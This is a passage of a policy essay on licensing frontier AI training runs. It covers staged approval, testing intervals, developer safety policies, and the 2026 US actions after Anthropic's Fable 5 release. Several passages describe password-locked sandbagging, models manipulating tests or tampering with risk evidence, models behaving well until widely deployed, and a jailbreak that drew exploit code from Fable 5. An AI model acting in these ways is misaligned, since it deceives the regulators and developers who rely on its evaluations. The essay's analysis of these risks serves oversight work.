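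Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't belong to any one model. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Several smaller models working together might be as dangerous as a large one. The company could be required to vet staff, protect secrets and report new abilities without anyone having to forecast what its next training run would produce.

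Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company might split its spending between subsidiaries, though they think courts could deal with this because there are so few frontier developers. They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to firms that spend far less than $1 billion, and they admit they have no very good answer to that.

Their proposal is the most convincing alternative to licensing each run, but it determines only whom the rules cover. They leave open how strict the rules should be, from little more than disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants, so a government could adopt their proposal and still require permission for large runs. It might need to, because a company can start a run much riskier than its last one without changing its staff or security.

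## The argument that staged, conditional permission can work without a forecast

Under staged permission, officials can approve training without predicting what the finished model will be able to do. They only need to be confident that nothing terrible will happen before the next test, when they can use the results to decide whether to allow the next stage of training.

Approving each stage still requires a forecast, but a shorter and simpler one, because an upper limit on the harm is enough. A regulator can get such a limit by keeping each step small, so that little can change between tests, or by confining the experiment, so that a surprise does little damage. Drug trials rely mostly on small steps, and rocket launches mostly on confinement.

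### Drug trials

A company tests a new drug on animals before testing it on people. In the United States it then sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object before the first human trial. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, most of them healthy, to find out what doses they can tolerate. In Phase II they try it on up to a few hundred patients, and in Phase III on as many as several thousand, to see whether it works and what side effects it has. The FDA can halt a trial at any stage.

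Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, an analysis by the American trade group BIO and two partners, gives the success rate for each phase. At those rates, of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I, 520 go on to Phase II, 150 to Phase III and 87 to an application for approval, and the FDA approves 79. Before Phase I, officials have to judge only whether a few volunteers can take a low dose under medical supervision without serious harm, not which 79 drugs will be approved. Long experience helps them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that researchers already know many of the ways drugs injure people, such as liver damage, and have standard measurements for them.

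In March 2006 that judgement went badly wrong in London. The German company TeGenero had developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated the immune system. Researchers gave six healthy volunteers one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes all six were having a violent immune reaction, and their organs then began to fail. All survived, though one lost toes and fingertips. The staff had started the infusions about ten minutes apart, too close together to see how the first volunteer reacted before dosing the others.

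The dose was small compared with the monkeys' dose, but later calculations showed that it would have filled about 90% of the receptors the antibody was designed to bind to. The monkeys lacked those receptors on the cells that caused the reaction in people. An official inquiry recommended starting high-risk drugs at the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans, and treating one volunteer first. European regulators adopted both recommendations in 2007.

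Even a cautious schedule fails if people ignore the results. In a 2016 drug trial in Rennes, France, staff gave five volunteers another dose the morning after a sixth went to hospital. The sixth died, and several of the others fell ill. European regulators then asked for clearer rules on when a trial must stop.

A staged AI licence could fail if a fourfold increase in compute looked like a small step but produced a large gain in ability. It could also fail if a company explained away a worrying test, as the operators of the Fermi 1 reactor did with their temperature readings.

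### Rocket launches

The FAA can license a rocket that will quite possibly explode. It limits the expected casualties among the public, which means the average number of people who would be killed or seriously injured if the same launch took place many times. *Certified Safe* gives the limit as 0.0001 for a launch, counting debris, toxic gases and blast. In simplified form, the calculation for debris is

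E = p × q × a × d.

- E is the expected number of casualties.
- p is the chance that the rocket fails.
- q is the chance that a failure drops debris where people live.
- a is the area that dangerous debris would cover.
- d is the number of people per square kilometre there.

A hypothetical rocket has a 50% chance of failing and flies out over the sea. One failure in 1,000 drops debris over 0.001 square kilometres of a coast with 80 people per square kilometre. Expected casualties are 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 80 = 0.00004, within the limit of 0.0001. If the rocket were certain to fail, the figure would be 0.00008, still within the limit. If the same rocket flew over a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre, where any failure would drop debris on them, its failure rate would have to be below 1 in 30,000. The flight path therefore matters far more than any forecast of whether the rocket will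 work.

SpaceX launched its first complete Starship on these terms in April 2023, after Elon Musk had given it about a 50% chance of reaching orbit. It broke up over the Gulf of Mexico about four minutes after lift-off, and nobody reported an injury. But the system meant to destroy a rocket that goes off course took about 40 seconds to work, much longer than intended. The FAA did not allow another flight until SpaceX had changed that system.

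Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could eventually approve training runs as they approve launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The equivalent of launching over the sea would be to keep the model's weights in a secure data centre, cut off from outside networks, and let only a few testers use them. While that confinement holds, what the model can do matters much less.

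The comparison no longer holds if the confinement fails. Debris stops when it hits the ground, and officials can count the people under the flight path, but a thief can copy a stolen model any number of times. Engineers also have decades of data on falling debris but very little on how often a model might be stolen or escape on its own, so nobody has a reliable value for q. Salvador thinks it is unreasonable to expect the FAA's precision for frontier AI.

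### One training run, stage by stage

Suppose a company used 10²⁴ FLOP to train its last model and wants to use 10²⁶ for the next one. Salvador and Smith have each proposed licences that would cover such a run. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes one too. Together, the three proposals contain most of the parts of a staged licence.

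The company starts by reporting how much compute it plans to use. In Salvador's scheme, a board of officials and independent experts examines the application and its estimates for each checkpoint. A regulator who wanted to avoid such a long forecast could ask only for the worst that the model could plausibly do before the first full test, and the reasons to think the company's precautions would contain it. Belfield proposes a structured safety argument like those for nuclear plants, but it would include evidence of the capabilities the company expects.

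Inspectors check security before training starts. Smith would require secure buildings and hardware, limits on who can access the weights, and a programme to guard against disloyal employees. ControlAI would also license every data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second and require its operator to check who the customers are. About 320 Nvidia A100 chips would reach that speed, but they would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so licensing centres that small would mainly help catch companies that split a run between several sites.

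During training, the company saves checkpoints and tests them. Smith would make the licence depend on tests at regular intervals. Salvador suggests running tests that need few resources very often and the full set less often, to catch sudden improvements quickly. Testers would fine-tune each checkpoint first, because a half-trained model can otherwise look weaker than it is.

Salvador's scheme has no true hold points during training. A run that misses its forecast normally continues under revised estimates, and the board would pause it only in an extreme case, such as a model matching the best in the world just a third of the way through training. The regulator would therefore have to justify stopping a run, while a hold point would put the burden on the company, a difference that matters most when the results are ambiguous.

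When training ends, the company will want its own staff to use the model, often to help build the next one. Salvador would count this as deployment and forbid it without approval. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. The company would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, it could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

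Before a public release, the company would have to show that the model met a list of safety requirements. Salvador would have the regulator add special requirements for unusual features, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. The regulator would have full access to the model and could repeat some of the company's tests without revealing in advance which ones. The approval would name the permitted uses and make all others illegal.

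The three proposals compare as follows:

| | *Certified Safe* | Smith | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier models, with no fixed threshold | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Forecast of abilities | Required for each checkpoint | Not among the suggested conditions | Not among the stated conditions |
| During training | Frequent tests, with a pause in extreme cases | Tests at regular intervals | A board that can order a shutdown |
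| After training | Approval for named uses | Separate release licence | Separate licence for each application |

ControlAI would also ban outright any AI that can surpass human intelligence at general tasks, escape its environment, or improve other AI systems. Developers already use AI to do AI research, which the last ban would forbid. A training run could still produce a banned ability unexpectedly, so someone would have to test for it early enough to act on the result.

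### How far apart the tests can be

Suppose the regulator requires a full test each time compute rises fourfold, starting from the 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the company's last model. A run with 100 times as much compute would need four tests, at 4%, 16%, 64% and 100% of the way through, with the last step cut short because the run ends before compute quadruples again. If the run lasts 74 days, the tests fall on about days 3, 12, 47 and 74.

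Each step is safe only if the model can't pass from a warning level to a danger level between two tests. Say the regulator sets the warning level at 10% success on a simulated cyberattack and the danger level at 50%. In the worst case, the model scores just under 10% on one test and then trains all the way to the next. If success follows the S-shaped curve that van Adrichem and colleagues used,

success = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

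where z rises by b for every tenfold increase in compute, then multiplying compute by k raises z by b log₁₀ k. Going from 10% to 50% takes a rise of ln 9, or about 2.2, so the step is safe if

b log₁₀ k < 2.2.

Here is how far a model just below the warning level would get by the next test, for a gradual curve (b = 2) and a steep one (b = 6):

| Compute between tests | Steps in a hundredfold rise | Success at next test, gradual curve | Success at next test, steep curve |
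|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 7 | 17% | 40% |
| Rises fourfold | 4 | 27% | 80% |
| Rises sixfold | 3 | 34% | 92% |

Even the sixfold interval leaves time to react on the gradual curve, but only the twofold interval does on the steep one. A regulator who knew b could choose a suitable interval. That would require a forecast, though, and the value of b for one ability may be wrong for another.

If an ability appears all at once, no interval between tests is short enough to give warning. A model could score zero on day 12 and 80% on day 13. Frequent tests would still shorten the time during which the company has a dangerous model without knowing it. But some abilities may appear partly at random, so an earlier run that followed the same plan would not reliably show when to test.

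A staged licence therefore can't depend on warnings alone. At every stage, security has to be good enough for a model that has already passed the danger level, just as launch rules account for the possibility that a rocket explodes. That security makes it possible to stop and investigate after a sudden jump in capability, which could otherwise cause harm before the next test.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model quickly. A checkpoint saved on day 47 can therefore look weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute. Testers can correct for this by copying the checkpoint and briefly training the copy at a low learning rate before testing it.

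### The intervals that developers chose

Three leading developers once set their testing intervals by compute. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to run tests every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

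Anthropic also tried to leave a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning level and the danger level, so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after one test and its effective compute quadruples by the next, so it can grow by a factor of only 1.5 before reaching the danger level. In the 74-day run, the testers would then have about a day and a half after the first test, six days after the second and a little over three weeks after the third.

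The system did not work as planned. On its policy's history page, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic also had difficulty making the short forecast that hold points depend on. It admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold gap, because its techniques could not predict such a gap with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

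The other developers also moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the twofold trigger and tied testing mainly to new models and deployments that might reach a danger threshold. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision kept the idea of an early warning but no longer set the testing interval as a multiple of compute.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy therefore replaces the earlier fixed safety levels with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety.

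Testing at fixed time intervals catches improvements that add little compute, but capabilities grow more between tests when progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles every seven months, it grows 1.8 times in six months. If it doubles every four months, it grows 2.8 times. A regulator could require a test after a set rise in compute, a set number of weeks, or a marked improvement on cheap daily tests, whichever comes first.

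### Money already spent, and delay

Justice Douglas's worry about the momentum of a half-built reactor applies to a half-trained model too, but a developer can stop more easily than a reactor company. In the example, the developer has used only 4% of the compute by the first test and 16% by the second, and it can use the same chips for something else if the regulator stops the run. By the third test it has used 64%. The early tests should therefore be thorough, even though the model is still weak, and a company shouldn't be able to put off the difficult tests until the end.

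The regulator can also reduce the pressure by deciding before the run begins what would justify stopping it. Drug companies accept that more than 40% of drugs fail in Phase III, after enormous spending, partly because they agree in advance what a trial has to show. Salvador's scheme is less firm, since the regulator and the company would negotiate the release requirements during training. As an example of how such negotiations can go, Salvador notes that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from one of its certification requirements.

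A company's own promise to stop is weaker still. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now says it can't commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's proposal for common limits responds to the same problem. A licensing law would remove much of this excuse by binding every developer in the country, but competition from abroad would remain.

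Delay is harder to avoid. If each test caused a two-week delay, the company's staff would wait 130 days to use the model instead of 74. The regulator could let training continue during tests, as Anthropic once planned, but this works only if the gap between warning and danger is large enough. Another solution, which annawang prefers, is to delay the model's use but not its training. A rule that stopped training would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in method would pile up during the wait.

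That seems right for a model that can't do much harm until someone uses it, but less convincing for one that might be stolen or might attack the systems it is training on. Regulators can also get faster with practice. Salvador notes that the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but still counts delay among the deepest problems because no AI developer's lead lasts more than about a year. Good design can shorten the delay, but a government would have to decide whether the remaining protection is worth the lost time.

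### Harm before release

A model can be stolen as soon as it exists, whereas Carpenter and Ezell see little risk of anyone seizing a drug that has failed its trials. Staged permission can address this in principle by requiring security from the first day and raising it as the model improves, but companies may not be able to provide that security. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Anthropic now recommends roughly the fourth level for all developers whose models could replace top research teams, but does not promise to meet it on its own. A regulator who strictly enforced this condition might have to refuse even the first stage of some training runs.

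Secret use inside the company is a harder problem. After an approved run, a developer could copy the model and use it internally before the regulator had finished its review. Filing a fingerprint of the weights would prove which model the testers examined, but not that nobody was using another copy. Salvador also considers this a deep problem and recommends protecting and rewarding employees who report it. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests, and regulators learned of the devices in 2015 from an employee who disobeyed instructions. Rewards would make such reports more likely, but the regulator would still depend on someone reporting the secret use.

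### Abilities that emerge after the test

A checkpoint may pass its tests and then become dangerous through post-training or better tools. A licence can deal with much of this by treating a large reinforcement-learning run as a new stage with its own hold points, and by requiring testers to try the best available methods on every checkpoint. Testers don't always use these methods. In October 2024, Anthropic found that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

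Salvador proposes repeating the tests after release, using whatever new techniques people have found. This works only if companies run the tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI regulator could make permission expire unless the company repeated its tests on time. But such a condition can't help after a company publishes the weights, because outsiders can keep training the model and nobody can take it back. Before allowing publication, a regulator would have to consider what the most skilful outsiders might get the model to do.

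### Tests that miss the danger

Every hold point depends on the tests. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also perform below its ability in a test. Salvador describes experiments in which researchers trained models to perform like weaker ones unless a prompt contained a password. A company could use the same method to mislead a regulator.

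The model itself might also interfere with the tests. Anthropic expects that it will still be able to argue that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it does not guarantee this in its current policy, because models may become better able to detect and manipulate testing. According to the policy, AI systems might also eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Anyone reviewing the assessment would then have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence.

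Anthropic also accepts in its policy that the safety argument can rely heavily on a model's limited abilities at first but will need other support as models improve. In February 2026 the company reported that it was already becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. The regulator's short forecast would therefore become less reliable as models improved and the forecast mattered more.

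Testing more often would not solve this. Four tests that each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a danger would all miss it only about 6% of the time. If they had the same blind spot, they could all miss it 50% of the time. Using different testers and methods would reduce this problem, though the testers might all overlook a danger that nobody had imagined.

During training, strong confinement can make up for a danger that tests miss. Most of that confinement ends at public release, so the regulator has to trust the tests. The company could begin with a small group of vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and widen access slowly. That would limit the damage from some mistakes and give people time to notice others. It would do little about a model that behaved well until it had wide access, and a schedule of hold points can't replace a test that could detect such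 a model.

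## What AI rules and approvals since 2023 have asked for

Anyone writing a rule for frontier AI has to decide what a developer can reasonably know at each stage of making a model. Most rules since 2023 cover compute and precautions before training, and dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. A 2024 California bill at first included a judgement about abilities before training, but legislators removed that part.

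In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first American rule, which required companies to report to the government any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also had to describe how they were protecting the model and share the results of their safety tests. Companies could provide all of this from their own plans and records. The order gave officials no power to refuse a training run, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

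### California asks for a forecast, then drops it

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and others that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. Such capabilities included helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties, and causing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

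This is a forecast that an ability will stay absent, which is the kind that experiments on smaller models support least. The bill offered developers an easier way to make it, which was to show that the new model would be less capable than an existing model already known to be safe. But a company at the frontier is usually trying to beat existing models, so it could rarely have used this route.

A developer who could not make the determination could still train the model, but first had to secure the model, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The developer also had to test the model after training. The determination was a forecast that let a developer avoid these precautions. No official had to approve the training run in either case. A developer who claimed the exemption had to certify the forecast to a new state office under penalty of perjury, although nobody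 had a rigorous method of making it.

By the time the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, it had removed the determination, the perjury clause and the new office, and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The security, shutdown and protocol requirements still applied before training. After training, and before using or releasing the model, a developer now had to assess whether it could cause or enable a catastrophe, and could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable.

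Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model would be used in a risky setting. Both objections concern the use of compute to measure danger. The final bill no longer required a forecast before training, so the veto is not evidence of whether developers could have made one.

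Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they test for and address catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law doesn't require developers to get approval at any stage. A crude threshold matters less in such a law, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds it only has to do some extra paperwork.

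### Europe asks for notice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble justifies this early notice on the grounds that companies have to allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

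The two weeks run from the moment the developer knows that a run will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, so the notice can arrive before the run starts. The 50,000 Nvidia A100 chips in the earlier example would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just over a week and 10²⁶ in ten and a half weeks. If the two weeks ran only from the crossing, the Commission might not hear about that run until it was three weeks old.

The Commission learns from this notice how large the run will be, but little about what the model will be able to do. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The developer has to make that case itself, and has to base it on a forecast if training is unfinished. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Training can continue in the meantime, though the Commission can later order the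 developer to restrict the model or take it off the market.

The code of practice accompanying the Act comes closer to requiring a forecast of ability. Companies that sign it estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they don't need the Commission to accept it before they train.

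| Rule | What triggers it | When the developer must act | Forecast of abilities before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Training or planning a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | While planning and training | No |
| SB 1047 as introduced (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | Before training, with tests afterwards | Yes, to avoid the precautions |
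| SB 1047 as passed (2024, vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Precautions before training, risk assessment before use | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing | Only to claim an exception |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | Mainly at release | No |

### Washington, June to November 2026

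The federal government turned to models' abilities after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking skills in April 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directed the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also ask whether a model still under development will be covered.

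The trigger is therefore a measured ability, and the main review comes after training. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join.

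On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either version, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

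The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

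On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as the company put it in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also stopped harmless requests more often.

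During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, the first time American officials had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

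In early August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the contents. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. These are sensible conditions for a hold point, and they resemble the proposals to delay internal use. But the framework did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, and it left out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

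### The administration's account

Officials say they acted because of a security risk and because Anthropic would not cooperate. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in June that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks. IAPP, citing Politico, quotes another official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

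Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls. Several of the outlet's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything.

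Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the decision was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. He said this kind of letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

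If a model gives attackers new abilities, allowing time to repair vulnerable systems is a good reason to delay it. The main factual dispute is whether Fable 5 did so. Fox Business reported that the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, while Anthropic found that it produced only routine work that other models could do. If Anthropic was right, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. The government has not published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, so outsiders must rely mostly on tests by Anthropic, which had a lot at stake.

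### Secret criteria and unpredictable models

These events involved finished models, so they don't show whether licensing before training would work, though its opponents might cite them because officials decided case by case and companies couldn't tell what would satisfy them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, testers from two governments and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Better forecasting would not have helped, because nobody had told Anthropic how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act.

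When a company plans its next model, secret criteria compound the uncertainty about what the model will be able to do. Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will score between 60 and 80 on the government's hacking test. If the published threshold were 50, the developer would know that the model would be covered, and if it were 90, that it would not. The developer would be unsure only if the threshold fell within the forecast range. If the threshold is secret, the developer has to guess, however good its forecast is. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether the models they were developing would be covered.

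Some uncertainty about the technology remains after training. Anthropic says no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and the industry has no agreed way to grade them. It has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would grade a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Fable 5's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government could adopt such a scale without being able to predict the next jailbreak, though it shouldn't leave companies to write the standard for their own products.

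There is a case for some secrecy. If a hacking test's questions became public, developers could train models to pass it, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worried the government. Officials could publish the kind of ability that counts, the steps of the review and the grounds for a refusal without causing either problem. The order classified the test and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

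The White House went through the framework with the companies it invited. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these were the large companies and that open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition from both left and right has asked for the framework to be published. After the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued, the administration agreed in September to produce documents but then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

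### Whether this is already licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. In Conner's view no single step did, but when officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the company could see what had happened to Anthropic. Conner worries most about favouritism, since an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or clear a friendly company's model and block a rival's. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

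Kessler's remark about "tools at our disposal" is good evidence for Conner's view, because a programme is hardly voluntary if the government threatens companies that stay out. There is no evidence that officials have used the programme to help a political party. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

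Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, suspected in late June that the administration had no criteria to publish. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote that the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos, and that few of its officials had experience with frontier AI. Ball was about to join OpenAI, whose own model the government was restricting at the time, and disclosed this in the article.

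Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both received permission for general release within about two weeks, before the White House had finished its framework. Ball had been too pessimistic in expecting the government to refuse every such request until it had a standard. The approvals still support Ball's larger point. Officials granted them without a published standard, so another developer could learn little from them about how to get approval.

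### What would replace it

Most of the remedies proposed in 2026 would give the government legal power to stop a dangerous model and require the government to explain its decision, but they differ in who has to act first.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes that developers be required to pass a review of every frontier model before its public release, and that a model that fails stay unreleased. Either the Commerce Department's testing centre or private auditors licensed by the government could conduct the review. Evaluations would run throughout development, but a company would not need approval to start training. Sexton would raise the testing centre's budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million, because it is now too small to test models systematically.

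Sexton's main criticism of the bills already in Congress is that they never require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would let a training run go ahead unless someone found a reason to stop it. A private auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development.

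The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and send its own examiners to check them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* applies to companies that have begun a run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $100 million on training in the past year. It bases its standards on what models can do and how companies behave, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities", which rules out refusing a run because of a forecast. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect trigger, because more efficient methods may let models trained with less compute match today's frontier. It wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

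In an emergency, ARI's proposal would let senior officials immediately halt training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June without a court hearing. Under ARI's rule, the government would have had to go to court within 72 hours or let the models return.

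ARI also wants each developer's framework to state in advance when the developer will stop. In ARI's example, a dispute over whether a safeguard is good enough should halt further development until someone resolves it. That is close to a hold point, but it would apply to a run already under way, after tests or inspections had produced results that people could dispute.

Anthropic has said since June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. On 16 October, Politico published a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress that would make this power hard to use. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not license the outside evaluators, and it would override some state laws.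 Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

None of these proposals would make a developer get permission before training, as the permit process in the Ban Superintelligence Act would.
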